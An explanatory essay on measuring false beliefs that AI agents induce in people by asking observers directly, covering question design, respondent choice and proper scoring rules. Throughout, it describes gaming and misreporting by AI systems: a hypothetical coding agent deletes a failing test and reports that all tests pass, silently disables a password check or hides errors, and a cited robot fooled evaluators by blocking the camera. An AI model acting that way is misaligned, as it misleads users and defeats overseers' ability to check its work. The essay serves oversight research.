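# Asking people what they believe to detect false beliefs induced by AI

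## Why ask people what an AI has led them to believe

Belief elicitation means asking people directly what they believe, often in the form of a probability. Economists and psychologists use it to study how people judge uncertain events. It can also help people oversee AI systems, which now do a great deal of work that nobody watches from start to finish. An AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, may run hundreds of commands and then give its user a one-paragraph summary. The user forms beliefs about the work from that summary, and one way to check them is to ask the user what happened and compare the answer with the truth.

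Here, an *observer* is a person who forms beliefs from seeing some or all of what an AI system does, or from reading the system's report of it. An *induced false belief* is a false belief that the observer holds because of what the AI did or said, and would not otherwise hold. If someone was already convinced that a program worked when an agent started working on it, the agent did not induce that belief, even if it is false.

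Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result, and this one fails because the code has a bug. The agent deletes the test, runs the remaining ones and reports that all tests pass. The report is true, since every test that still exists passes, but the programmer concludes from it that the bug is gone. Here the *target proposition*, the statement the observer will be asked about and which the investigator knows to be true or false, is "the bug has been fixed". It is false, and the investigator can confirm this by restoring the deleted test and running it. A colleague who noticed the deletion in the changed files would not believe it. So an investigator who finds the deletion in the logs still doesn't know whom the agent misled.

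Most definitions of deception require more than an induced false belief. Under an influential definition that Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023, restated in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), the deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision, the target believes something false, and the deceiver does not believe it. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), does not require intention, but it does require that the observer's response bring the system some actual or potential benefit. It therefore excludes hallucinations, which are fabrications that bring the system no benefit. An AI can induce a false belief without either intention or benefit. If the coding agent deleted the test by mistake, the programmer is just as wrong about the bug. Investigators who count induced false beliefs can thus avoid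 disputes about what the agent intended, but their count will include honest mistakes as well as deceit.

### True statements, omissions and silent acts

Checking only the accuracy of an AI's statements would miss many of the false beliefs it induces, though it would be simpler than questioning its observers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked American participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100, before and after talking with a language model. In one experiment, with 818 participants, OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it was assigned to argue for the theory, belief rose by 4.55 points on average.

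An automated fact-checker rated 5.9% of the model's claims in those conversations as false, so falsehoods might account for some of the rise. They probably do not account for most of it, because belief still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The same checker rated 91% of the theories as false. The instruction to be truthful helped, since belief rose by 11.9 points without it, and the model ended up not arguing for the theory at all in about 15% of the conversations where it had the instruction. But a monitor that checked the remaining conversations claim by claim would have passed nearly every claim.

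*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) examines how a model can slant a set of true facts. Twelve language-model configurations were given the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, once with neutral instructions and once with an institutional goal such as raising enrolment. Across 160 scenarios, the models seldom left facts out, but they put the favourable ones earlier and chose wording that suited the goal, such as calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". A judge model scored the framing of each expression of a fact as −1, 0 or 1, and the goal raised the average score by between 0.15 and 0.30. The study did not question any readers, so these scores don't measure how much an early benefit or a "just" changes what someone believes.

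Omissions mislead when the observer takes silence for good news. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a small theoretical case in which an agent installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. If the log shows no errors, the user cannot tell whether the agent left the system alone or hid a failed installation. A user who leans towards the optimistic reading will rate the hidden failure above the visible one. The deleted test is a similar case, because a failing test is a kind of error message and the agent removed it.

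An agent can sustain a false belief in someone else without using words. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a game in which one player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. That player either defends or retreats. An opponent sees the move but not the player's strength, then chooses whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the player is weak. The weak player's best policy is to defend, as a strong player would. The opponent then doesn't attack, acting as if the player were strong, so when the player is weak, the decision to defend has sustained a false belief.

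Language models can plan moves like this. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models goals such as making one character believe that an object was in a room when it was not. The models could pursue these goals only by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5, the best of the six, succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one to beat the human participants. All the models did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. However, the characters were simulated, and a program used fixed rules to work out their beliefs from what each had witnessed. Real observers also guess, forget and grow suspicious, and there are no such rules for working out what they believe.

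### Penalising predicted false beliefs

A designer might hope to deal with the problem inside the agent, by making false beliefs costly to it. This takes an *observer model*: the AI's or its designer's representation of what an observer sees and concludes. Write $\tau$ for everything that happens in a session, $V(\tau)$ for the value of the completed task, and $x$ for the truth of the target proposition (1 if true, 0 if false). Let $\hat b$ be the probability that the observer will give to the proposition according to the observer model. The agent then chooses its behaviour to maximise

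$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,V(\tau) - \lambda\,|\hat b - x|\,\big],$$

the expected task value minus a weight $\lambda$ times the predicted error in the observer's belief.

Some invented numbers show how this works for the coding agent. Say that work which the programmer accepts is worth 1, and that a real fix costs 0.3 in effort, leaving 0.7. Say also that a programmer who reads "all tests pass" gives a probability of 0.9 that the bug is fixed, whatever the agent did. With an accurate observer model, deleting the test scores $1 - 0.9\lambda$ and fixing the bug scores $0.7 - 0.1\lambda$, so the real fix wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.375. (Deleting the test and admitting it scores nothing, because the programmer sends the work back.)

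Suppose the observer model's only mistake is to assume that the programmer inspects every changed file. It predicts that after the deletion the programmer will give the proposition a probability of 0, which is the correct value. The predicted error is therefore 0, although the programmer's actual error is 0.9. Deletion scores 1 and the real fix scores 0.7. Changing $\lambda$ can't reverse this order, because $\lambda$ multiplies a predicted error of 0.

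The general relation is short. If $b$ is what the observer actually believes, then

$$|b - x| \;\le\; |\hat b - x| + |b - \hat b|.$$

The real error can be as large as the predicted error plus the observer model's own mistake about the observer, and the penalty applies only to the predicted error. An observer model that is right on average is not enough, because an agent that searches through many plans for a high score will favour those with high task value and low predicted error, and a plan that misleads people in a way the model misses has both. Measuring the model's mistake requires knowing the observer's actual belief, $b$. The direct way to learn it is to ask, although an agent trained against the answers might learn to exploit the questions.

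Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, built a working penalty of this kind. In one of their tasks, a language model plays a seller who wants a buyer to view a house. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the change in distance between the buyer's beliefs about the house and its true features from the start of the dialogue to the end, divided by the number of the seller's turns. A model trained to keep this measure low scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned version. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

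The buyer in these dialogues was a language model, and Abdulhai and colleagues estimated its beliefs with a further query to a language model. They also had 20 human annotators rate 60 dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment tracked those ratings better than four other measures did, with a correlation of 0.79, which is decent evidence that it captures what people call deceptive. But the annotators were judging conversations they took no part in, and nobody asked a human buyer whether the house had a garage. The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is therefore in the error a language model predicted for the buyer.

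This gap appeared in an early case with human evaluators. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, in which a person repeatedly picks the better of two short video clips of a system's behaviour. The system learns a model of the person's preferences from these choices and trains itself to satisfy it. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it on video, and evaluators approved. Nobody had written an explicit observer model, but the training method implicitly assumed that evaluators saw exactly what the robot had done. Under this assumption, the predicted error in their beliefs is always zero.

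The designers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. This fix depended on someone happening to notice that the evaluators were wrong. Asking the evaluators "Is the hand holding the ball?" and comparing their answers with the positions stored in the simulator would have exposed the error without that luck.

Lang and colleagues later proved that the problem is general. They studied training from human comparisons when the human sees only part of what happens, and what they see is fully determined by what happened. Such training favours the behaviour that looks best to the human. If that behaviour is worse than the best available, it must make the human overestimate results more than the best behaviour would, spend effort on making a good impression, or do both.

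### What counts as a belief

To compare an observer's belief with the truth, an investigator has to decide what a belief is. Two accounts of belief lead to different measurements.

The first treats a belief as a quantity in the observer's head. Lang and colleagues model it as a probability distribution over the sequences of events that could have produced what the observer saw. They use this to define overestimation error as the amount by which the value the observer expects exceeds the true value. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) object that people do not hold distributions over whole sequences of events, and that no designer could write one out. They suppose that people think in terms of features, which are high-level properties that a piece of behaviour can have to different degrees. Each piece of behaviour then has two lists of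 numbers, one for the actual strength of each feature and one for the strength the observer believes it has.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator judges computer code on four features: security vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. One block of code is valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator overlooks, so its actual features are (1, 0, 0, 1) but the evaluator believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any block, the ratings could equally come from someone who hates vulnerabilities or someone who likes them, and a system trained on the ratings may learn to reward vulnerabilities. Adding a block whose vulnerability the evaluator does spot removes the ambiguity, even if the earlier mistake is never corrected, provided the designer knows what the evaluator believed about each block. Lang and Forré concede that designers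 will not know this exactly, and suggest using large AI models to approximate it. Asking evaluators what they believed is another way to get this information and to check any approximation.

Under this account, beliefs are best measured with one question per feature. In the deleted-test example, the features are "the bug has been fixed", "the remaining tests pass" and "a test has been deleted". Their actual values are (0, 1, 1), but the programmer believes (1, 1, 0). Separate questions would identify both errors and show that the middle belief, the only one the agent's report addressed, is true. When a feature is either present or absent, the natural answer is a probability, which gives more information than a yes or no. A report that moves programmers from 0.5 to 0.7 on a false proposition has misled them somewhat, but a yes-or-no question might miss the change.

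The second account, which Ward and colleagues call acceptance, defines belief by how people act. As Starace and colleagues restate it, someone believes a proposition if they act as though they had observed it to be true, and would act differently if they observed it to be false. Researchers can measure acceptance by watching what people choose and, ideally, by intervening. For example, researchers could show the programmer the deleted test and see whether they still add the agent's change to the shared code.

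The accounts can disagree about the same person. In the game of strong and weak players, both kinds defend, so the opponent learns nothing from seeing a defence and accurately keeps the probability of a strong player at 0.9. By the standard of acceptance, the same opponent holds a false belief every time the player is weak. Whether the move induced that belief depends on the alternative it is compared with. The opponent would have believed the same without seeing any move, but would have known the player was weak if weak players retreated. The accounts can also disagree when the stakes change. If accepting a good change gains 1 and accepting a broken one loses 4, a programmer who wants the best expected result accepts when the probability that the change is good is above 0.8. If accepting a broken one loses 99, the threshold is 0.99. A programmer who puts the probability at 0.9 acts on the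 belief that the change is good in the first case but not in the second, although their estimate is the same in both.

Acceptance is useful to measure because harm usually comes from what people do, and people do not always act on the beliefs they state. But as Starace and colleagues point out, if a person would behave the same way whether the proposition were true or false, their behaviour cannot reveal what they believe about it. For example, many programmers in a hurry will accept any change that comes with a passing test run. Their acceptance of the agent's work does not show whether they think the bug is fixed, so an investigator who wants to know has to ask them.

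## Choosing the questions

Before questioning the programmer, an investigator has to choose a short list of target propositions from the agent's session. A session of several hundred commands could supply thousands, most of them unimportant. The useful ones concern what the AI did, the current state of the world, what the AI was trying to do, or what it will do next.

An observer can be right about what the AI did and wrong about the state of the code, or the reverse. For example, a programmer may know that the agent deleted a test but suppose that the test was out of date and the code was fine all along. The logs show whether "The agent deleted a test" is true, and running the restored test shows whether "The bug has been fixed" is true.

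Aims are harder to check, because investigators can tell from the logs that the agent deleted the test, but not whether it was hiding the bug or mistook the test for a duplicate. They can be surer of the aim in an experiment that assigns one. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive, such as extracting personal data, and the researchers wrote belief statements to match each incentive. Before and after the conversation, people who asked whether companies can be trusted with their data gave a rating from 0 to 100 to the statement that companies generally act in users' best interests. Writing items from the aim is efficient, but that statement is a generalisation with no agreed truth value, so the ratings can show that a belief changed but not that it became false.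 A target proposition would have to be checkable, such as the claim that a named company sells its users' location data.

Predictions are not yet true or false, but the investigator can test them by running the agent again. If the agent corrects the code in 60 of 100 similar tasks and the programmer predicted 95, the programmer was too optimistic.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, point out that any study that evaluates people's decisions needs a known truth. They argue that researchers can call the decisions biased only if participants also had enough information to work out the best response. Only 10 of 39 studies that reported shortcomings in decisions made with AI predictions met this condition. An investigator who is counting false beliefs needs to know only the truth, but a wrong answer is not evidence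 that the person was careless. A programmer who reads "all tests pass" and gives a probability of 0.9 that the bug is fixed may have reasoned well from a report that left out the deletion.

### The coverage problem

A questionnaire detects only the false beliefs its questions cover. Suppose the coding agent also turned off a check that stops people from saving passwords in the code, and didn't mention it. If every question is about the test, the programmer could answer them all correctly and still hold the more dangerous false belief that the password check is on.

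An investigator can write the questions by reading the log, imagining what someone who saw only the report would conclude, and writing a proposition wherever the two disagree. This relies on the investigator's own observer model, which can be wrong just as the agent's can. Survey research gives some idea of how many answers researchers fail to anticipate. Bit by Bit's *Wiki surveys* describes a 1979 experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some chose from a list of five things and others answered in their own words. Nearly 60% of the free answers were not on the list. In a later survey, New York's Mayor's Office started with 25 ideas for a greener city and let respondents add their own. They added 464, including 8 of the 10 that scored highest. Both surveys asked about preferences, which probably vary more than people's conclusions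 about a coding session, so investigators may miss a smaller share of what an AI's observers believe.

Open questions can reveal conclusions that the investigator didn't imagine, but they will rarely reveal assumptions that the observer has never put into words. The programmer would say that the password check is still on if asked, but won't write it unprompted because it never came to mind. Investigators have to get that question from the log, so they need to draw on both the log and the observers' own words. They can also include a catch-all proposition, such as "the agent changed nothing except what its report mentions". This covers many omissions at once, but an observer who wrongly accepts it has not shown which omissions matter.

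To estimate coverage, an investigator can put an open question to a fresh group of observers and check how many of the false statements in their answers correspond to an existing item. If 35 out of 50 do, the questionnaire covers 70% of the false beliefs that people volunteer. It probably covers less of what they believe, because unspoken assumptions are missing from the 50. (An agent trained against a fixed list might also learn to mislead people about whatever is not on it.)

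Gaps in what the questions cover make the count of false beliefs too low. The count still can't be treated as a minimum, because respondents who guess or agree carelessly can make it too high.

### Question formats and their errors

Open questions reveal the least about what the interviewer is checking. For example, "What did the agent do?" doesn't hint that a test might be missing. But an answer like "it sorted out the tests" could mean many things, so someone has to interpret it. According to *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, researchers came to prefer closed questions because free answers are difficult and expensive to categorize, not because open questions had proved to be weak measures of opinion. AI interviewers may change this preference, since they can ask what a vague answer meant.

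Answers to closed questions are easy to count, but the questions can suggest an answer. A programmer who had never thought of deletion may start to suspect it when asked "Did the agent delete the failing test?" A list of options has the same effect, and Pew Research Center (2025) warns that the number of options, their descriptions and their order can all influence the answers. If the alternatives to "it removed the test" are absurd, almost everyone will choose correctly, and the investigator won't learn what they believed before they saw the options.

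Agreement scales, which ask people whether they agree with a statement, are prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to answer "agree", "true" or "yes" whatever the question. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* measured this by randomly giving people either a claim about American politics or its negation. On one online panel, the share who accepted a claim was about 12 percentage points higher than the share who rejected its negation. On a panel with better respondents, the gap was about 5 points. Attention checks did not fully remove the bias on the worse panel, so the choice of panel matters as well as the wording.

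A simple correction is to use both wordings. Let $p_+$ be the share who agree that the bug has been fixed, and $p_-$ the share of a second random group who disagree that it has not been fixed. If the tendency to agree is equally strong for both wordings, it raises the first share and lowers the second by the same amount, so the corrected share is

$$\hat p = \frac{p_+ + p_-}{2}.$$

If 70% of people express the belief under the original wording and 54% do under the reversed wording, the average gives an estimate of 62%, so the original wording alone would have overstated the belief by 8 points. Asking people to choose between the two statements removes the "agree" option.

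Probabilities from 0 to 100 record how strongly people believe something, but some people answer 50 when they have no idea. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found implausibly many answers of 50 in surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The excess disappeared when people chose from a scale with explicit options instead of filling in a blank. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, then asked whether each answer was a good estimate or meant they did not know. People said they did not know more often after answering 50 than after giving other answers.

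In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Gouret (2015) tested the consistency of answers to an American survey about the stock market. Someone who says that an investment will be worth at least $1,100 next year, and then gives a 50% chance that it will be worth more than $1,000, cannot have had a definite estimate in mind. By this test, at least 65% of the answers of 50% were uninformative. Other answers, mostly round numbers, also failed, and made up at least 30% of the uninformative answers that Gouret identified. Discarding every answer of 50% would therefore remove some real estimates and leave many uninformative answers.

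These errors matter a good deal when the proposition is false. Suppose a bug is not fixed, but 40 programmers give a 90% probability that it is, and 60 answer 50% because they have no idea. The average is 66%, which makes it look as if everyone mildly holds the false belief, when the agent has convinced 40 people and left 60 with no view. Investigators should therefore report the whole distribution. A visual scale can also reduce the problem. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reports a Dutch survey in which people who marked a line from 0 to 100 used 50, 0 and 100 less often than people who had to supply a number.

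Replacing numbers with words like "likely" does not help. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that numbers, with or without words, separated high from low probabilities better than words alone and clustered less around fifty-fifty.

### Guesses and confidence

Researchers disagree about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* advises against it in surveys that ask patients which treatment they think they received. The share of patients who said they did not know was 60% in one trial and 99% in another, although the authors thought both trials had hidden the treatment equally well. They attribute such differences to the wording and to how the questioner and patient interact. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option* adds that the option can hide partial knowledge, as when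 someone has ruled out two answers but cannot choose among the rest.

But leaving out "don't know" can produce false data. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* quotes an expert on environmental health who ticked "low" whenever they did not know, because the questionnaire lacked that option. In an audit of an AI, a forced guess could be counted as a false belief. It seems best to offer "don't know", then ask those who choose it for their best guess and record the two answers separately. On a probability scale, anyone who answers 50 can be asked whether they mean an even chance or have no idea. Gouret found that other answers on the scale can also hide "no idea", so it would be safer to ask this about every answer.

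A separate question about confidence helps to distinguish people whom the AI has convinced from those who are guessing, but people overstate their confidence in falsehoods. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2022) asked people the same factual questions, on topics such as climate change and government budgets, in two surveys. People who were 100% certain of a correct answer in the first survey gave it an average probability of about 0.95 in the second, while those who were 100% certain of a wrong answer gave it about 0.75. Graham concludes that most of those who were certain of a wrong answer had worked out a plausible answer on the spot. A programmer who has just read "all tests pass" has better grounds for an answer than someone guessing about government budgets, so their false belief may be firmer. Asking some programmers again a few days later would show whether it is.

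Training can make confidence ratings more stable. Graham had people read four short vignettes about someone answering a question, guess how certain that person was, and then learn which rating fitted best. The training took 60 to 90 seconds and made wrong answers about 40% more stable over time.

### Order and filler items

Pew recommends starting with a pilot study that uses open questions, then writing closed questions whose options include the most common answers. Putting open questions first also suits a single questionnaire, because they reveal little about the closed ones, while a list of options can influence everything people write afterwards. Questions about the state of the code should come before any that mention deletion. People should also not be able to go back and change an answer after a later question has given them an idea.

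Even with careful ordering, five questions in a row about one test would make respondents suspicious. Filler questions, on topics that don't interest the investigator, make the purpose less obvious. Fillers with known answers also expose careless respondents. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a guide for American judges, explains that keeping respondents unaware of a survey's purpose and sponsor reduces bias.

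Order can also matter in ways that nobody anticipates. Effortmark's *Book review* of Schuman and Presser's work on survey questions reports that the effects of context can be very large and are hard to predict. An investigator who wants to compare two agents, or one agent in two different months, should therefore keep the order fixed. (When to ask is a separate decision, since interrupting people during a task can change how they carry it out.)

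### Who should answer

The user is the natural person to ask, because the user will act on the belief. Users also know things that others don't. For example, the programmer who wrote the missing test may notice that the number of passing tests is one too low. But a session usually has only one user, who may be busy, so investigators will often show the same report to other people instead.

These substitutes must resemble the users. Diamond and colleagues discuss a lawsuit over claims about software that helps police departments handle digital evidence. The respondents to a survey in that case should have been potential buyers, but they were people who used photographs in police work and had no influence on the purchase. Diamond and colleagues also warn that a survey about running shoes conducted at running events would reach unusually knowledgeable customers and overstate how well people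 recognise a design.

Experts in AI agents are also unrepresentative of programmers. Someone who has seen many agents delete tests will suspect it here, so a panel of such experts would make the report look less misleading than it is. Experts are more useful for establishing what the agent did and for suggesting questions. Laypeople may not know what a test is, so their answers about the bug would be mostly guesses. They are the right respondents when the product is for them, as with an agent that books travel. For the coding agent, the best substitutes for the user are working programmers with about the same experience as its users. Their answers can show how often the report misleads people like the user, but not whether it misled this particular user.

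### Six questions about the deleted test

The following questionnaire is for a programmer who has read the agent's report.

| Question and format | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "What did the agent do, and how do things stand now?" (own words) | False beliefs that the investigator didn't think of | Assumptions that the programmer doesn't mention |
| 2. "How likely is it that the bug behind the failing test is gone?" (visual scale from 0 to 100, then "Is that an estimate, or do you have no idea?") | The main false belief, even if it is weak | The reason for the belief |
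| 3. "If you gave the agent ten more failing tests, for how many would it correct the code?" (0 to 10) | Misplaced trust that could affect later work | Errors too small to detect with the available reruns |
| 4. "Did the agent write any documentation?" (yes, no, don't know; a filler item, and the answer is no) | People who say yes without thinking | People who say no without thinking |
| 5. "How did the agent get the tests to pass?" (corrected the code, rewrote the test, removed the test, don't know; then "How sure are you?" from 0 to 100) | A false belief about what the agent did | False beliefs that the list of options corrects |
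| 6. "What was the agent trying to do?" (fix the bug, only make the failure disappear, don't know) | A mistaken view of the agent's aim | Any error, if the investigator doesn't know the aim either |

The question about future tests comes third, before question 5, because a programmer who has seen "removed the test" among the options may trust the agent less. The answers are most useful in combination. A programmer who gives 90 on question 2 and then chooses "removed the test" on question 5 probably believed the bug was gone until they read that option, so the 90 should still count as a false belief. A programmer who has no idea how to answer question 2 and then chooses "corrected the code" with a confidence of 20 is more likely to be guessing.

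If the agent had also turned off the password check, questions 2 to 6 would not reveal that the programmer didn't know, and question 1 probably wouldn't either. An investigator who found the change in the log could replace the filler item with "Is the check for saved passwords still on?"

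## Paying people to report their beliefs truthfully

Well-chosen questions can still get poor answers. A programmer may click through a questionnaire to collect the fee, or understate their confidence in the agent to avoid looking gullible. Most surveys pay everyone the same amount, so respondents have no financial reason to be careful or candid. Economists often make the payment depend on the answer instead.

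A *scoring rule* sets a person's payment according to the probability they report and whether the proposition is true. It is *proper* if people maximize their expected payment by reporting exactly the probability they believe. The most widely used is the quadratic rule. *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013) traces it to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted to give weather forecasters a reason to report their honest opinions.

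### The quadratic rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a person actually gives to the target proposition, and $r$ the probability they report. Under the quadratic rule, the investigator pays $1-(1-r)^2$ dollars if the proposition is true and $1-r^2$ dollars if it is false. The person therefore expects to earn

$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-r^2] \;=\; 1 - p + 2pr - r^2 \;=\; 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2.$$

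The choice of $r$ affects only the last term, a penalty that is zero when the report matches the belief ($r = p$) and positive otherwise, so the rule is proper.

Someone whose belief is 0.7 earns $1 - 0.21 = 0.79$ in expectation by reporting 0.7. Reporting 0.5 earns 0.75, and reporting 1 earns 0.70.

These expectations use the person's own probability, which may be badly wrong. Suppose a programmer has read "all tests pass" and believes with probability 0.9 that the bug is fixed. They expect to earn 91 cents by answering honestly, but the bug is still there, so they receive 19. A colleague who answered 0.5 gets 75 cents. Misled people have a reason to reveal their false belief, but they earn less because they hold it. An investigator who asks about several sessions should wait until the end to tell people what they earned. Otherwise they will learn from low payments that the reports are misleading.

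The equation also shows that the incentive is weak near the truth. Misreporting by $d$ lowers the expected payment by $d^2$ dollars, so a programmer whose true belief is 0.9 can report 0.8, to look a little more sceptical, and lose only one cent on average. The investigator would have to raise the maximum payment to $100 to make that loss a dollar.

### Logarithmic and linear rules

Many other scoring rules are proper. Under the logarithmic rule, the payment is $a + b\ln r$ if the proposition is true and $a + b\ln(1-r)$ if it is false, where $b$ is positive. The expected payment changes with the report at the rate

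$$b\left(\frac{p}{r} - \frac{1-p}{1-r}\right),$$

which is positive when $r$ is below $p$, zero when they are equal and negative when $r$ is above $p$. Honesty is again the best policy.

The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0 or 1. Under the logarithmic rule, a person who reports 1 for a false proposition would owe an infinite sum, because $\ln 0$ is minus infinity, so in practice the investigator has to limit the reports or the losses. The rule is also very sensitive to differences between small probabilities. With $b = 1$, someone who believes 0.01 and reports 0.001 loses about 0.014 in expected payment, while someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.691, an error of the same size, loses about 0.0002. Under the quadratic rule, both lose about 0.00008. The logarithmic rule might therefore suit a question about a rare disaster, where probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 call for different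 precautions.

A linear rule, which pays someone who reports a probability $r$ an amount $r$ if the proposition is true and $1-r$ if it is false, is not proper. A person with a belief of 0.7 expects to earn 0.58 by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by reporting 1. Anyone whose belief is above 0.5 does best by reporting 1, so an investigator who used this rule might conclude that an agent's report had made people certain when it had only made them think the proposition more likely true than false.

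People respond to the difference between linear and proper rules, though not always at once. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment by Nelson and Bessler in which participants forecast a series of numbers over 40 rounds. Reports under the linear and quadratic rules were similar for the first 15 rounds and diverged later. In Palfrey and Wang's experiment, observers predicted the moves of people playing a game. Those paid by the linear rule gave the most extreme probabilities, and those paid by proper rules made better forecasts.

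### Risk aversion and payment in chances

The proof that the quadratic rule is proper assumes that people care only about the average amount they will earn. But many would accept a slightly lower average to avoid a bad outcome. For example, if the person with a belief of 0.7 reports 0.7, they receive 0.91 or 0.51, depending on the truth. If they report 0.6, they receive 0.84 or 0.64. Reporting 0.6 lowers their average earnings by only a cent and improves the worse outcome by 13 cents. If they report 0.5, they receive 0.75 for certain.

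Risk aversion therefore pulls reports towards 0.5. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of the money they receive does best by reporting about 0.65 when their actual belief is 0.7, and about 0.83 when it is 0.9. An investigator would underestimate how firmly such people hold a false belief.

When a rule pays a fixed sum for each report and outcome, a person's best report depends on their attitude to risk as well as their belief, so no such rule can make truthful reporting best for everyone. One solution is to pay in chances of winning a prize. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui's *binarized scoring rule*, published in 2013, does this with the quadratic formula. The programmer reports $r$, and the investigator establishes whether the proposition is true. The squared error is $(1-r)^2$ if it is true and $r^2$ if it is false. The investigator then draws a random number between 0 and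 1, with every value equally likely, and awards the prize if the squared error is smaller than the number drawn.

The chance of winning is therefore $1-(1-r)^2$ if the proposition is true and $1-r^2$ if it is false, the same expressions as before but now used as probabilities. A person with a belief of 0.7 has a 79% chance of winning if they report it and a 75% chance if they say 0.5. The only outcomes are prize or no prize, so anyone who prefers the prize should want the highest chance of it, however much they dislike risk. Schotter and Trevino report that Hossain and Okui tested the rule by asking participants for the probability of drawing a ball of a given colour. Answers were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the quadratic rule, especially among risk-averse participants.

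The *Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism* also pays people in chances to win a prize. It was originally a way to find out how much people would pay for something, and economists adapted it to probabilities. The programmer reports a probability $R$ that the bug is fixed, and the investigator draws a random number $t$ between 0 and 1. If $t$ is no greater than $R$, the programmer gets a bet that wins the prize if the bug is fixed. If $t$ is greater than $R$, they get a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability $t$.

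The report thus marks the point at which the programmer would rather have the ticket than the bet. Suppose they believe 0.7 but report 0.9. If the draw is 0.8, they are left with a bet that they think has a 70% chance of winning, when an honest report would have given them a ticket with an 80% chance. If they report 0.5 and the draw is 0.6, they get the ticket when they would have preferred the bet. Averaging over all draws, the chance of winning is

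$$Rp + (1-R)\,\frac{1+R}{2} \;=\; \frac{1+p^2}{2} - \frac{(R-p)^2}{2}.$$

Honest reporting is again best. The mechanism removes the effect of risk aversion, but it also halves the already weak incentive to be honest, since a misreport of $d$ costs $d^2/2$.

### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

A proper rule can still fail if people misunderstand it or want something other than the highest chance of winning. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule on a question whose honest answer they knew. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh that a computer would select either a red or a blue urn, and told them the probability that it would be red, such as eight in ten. The students then reported the probability that the urn was red, which they could do honestly by repeating the number they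 had been given.

The prize was $8, and each student gave this answer for ten scenarios. Everyone was told that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning. The treatments, with about 60 students in each, differed in what else students learned about the payment.

| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all scenarios | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
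| The chances of winning for every possible report, with feedback after each round | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the random draw, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Nothing further | 21.7% | 20.3% |

With full information, 85% of students gave a false report at least once. The errors averaged about 17 percentage points. When the true chance was not 50%, they went towards the centre more often than towards the nearest extreme. Without the numbers, the errors did not tend towards the centre.

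Suppose the true chance of red is 0.8. A student who reports 0.8 wins the prize with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 0.7 changes these to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue, but it is tempting because it looks like giving up 5 points to gain 15. One student explained that they had stayed at 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

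Danz and colleagues compared the treatments and attribute about 38% of the false reports in the full-information group to the task itself, for example to confusion about what to report. They attribute about 25% to difficulty combining the two chances, which the calculator solved, and the remaining 37% to some other feature of the incentives. Measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported.

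Two further treatments support the conclusion that the incentives caused the false reports. In one, students were given no numbers at the start but saw their chance of winning after each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In the other, 162 people chose directly among the pairs of chances, without being asked for a belief. They knew that the red chance would count with probability 20% or 30%, yet most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance, and many chose a more evenly balanced pair.

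The problem also appeared when students had to do more than repeat a stated number, which is an unusually easy task. They saw balls drawn from the selected urn and updated their estimates. When the correct answer was moderately far from 50%, those with full information about the payment answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those without the payment numbers. The older quadratic rule did no better. In an online test of that rule, 39.2% of reports about chances other than 50% were false when people had information about the payment, compared with 25.6% when they didn't.

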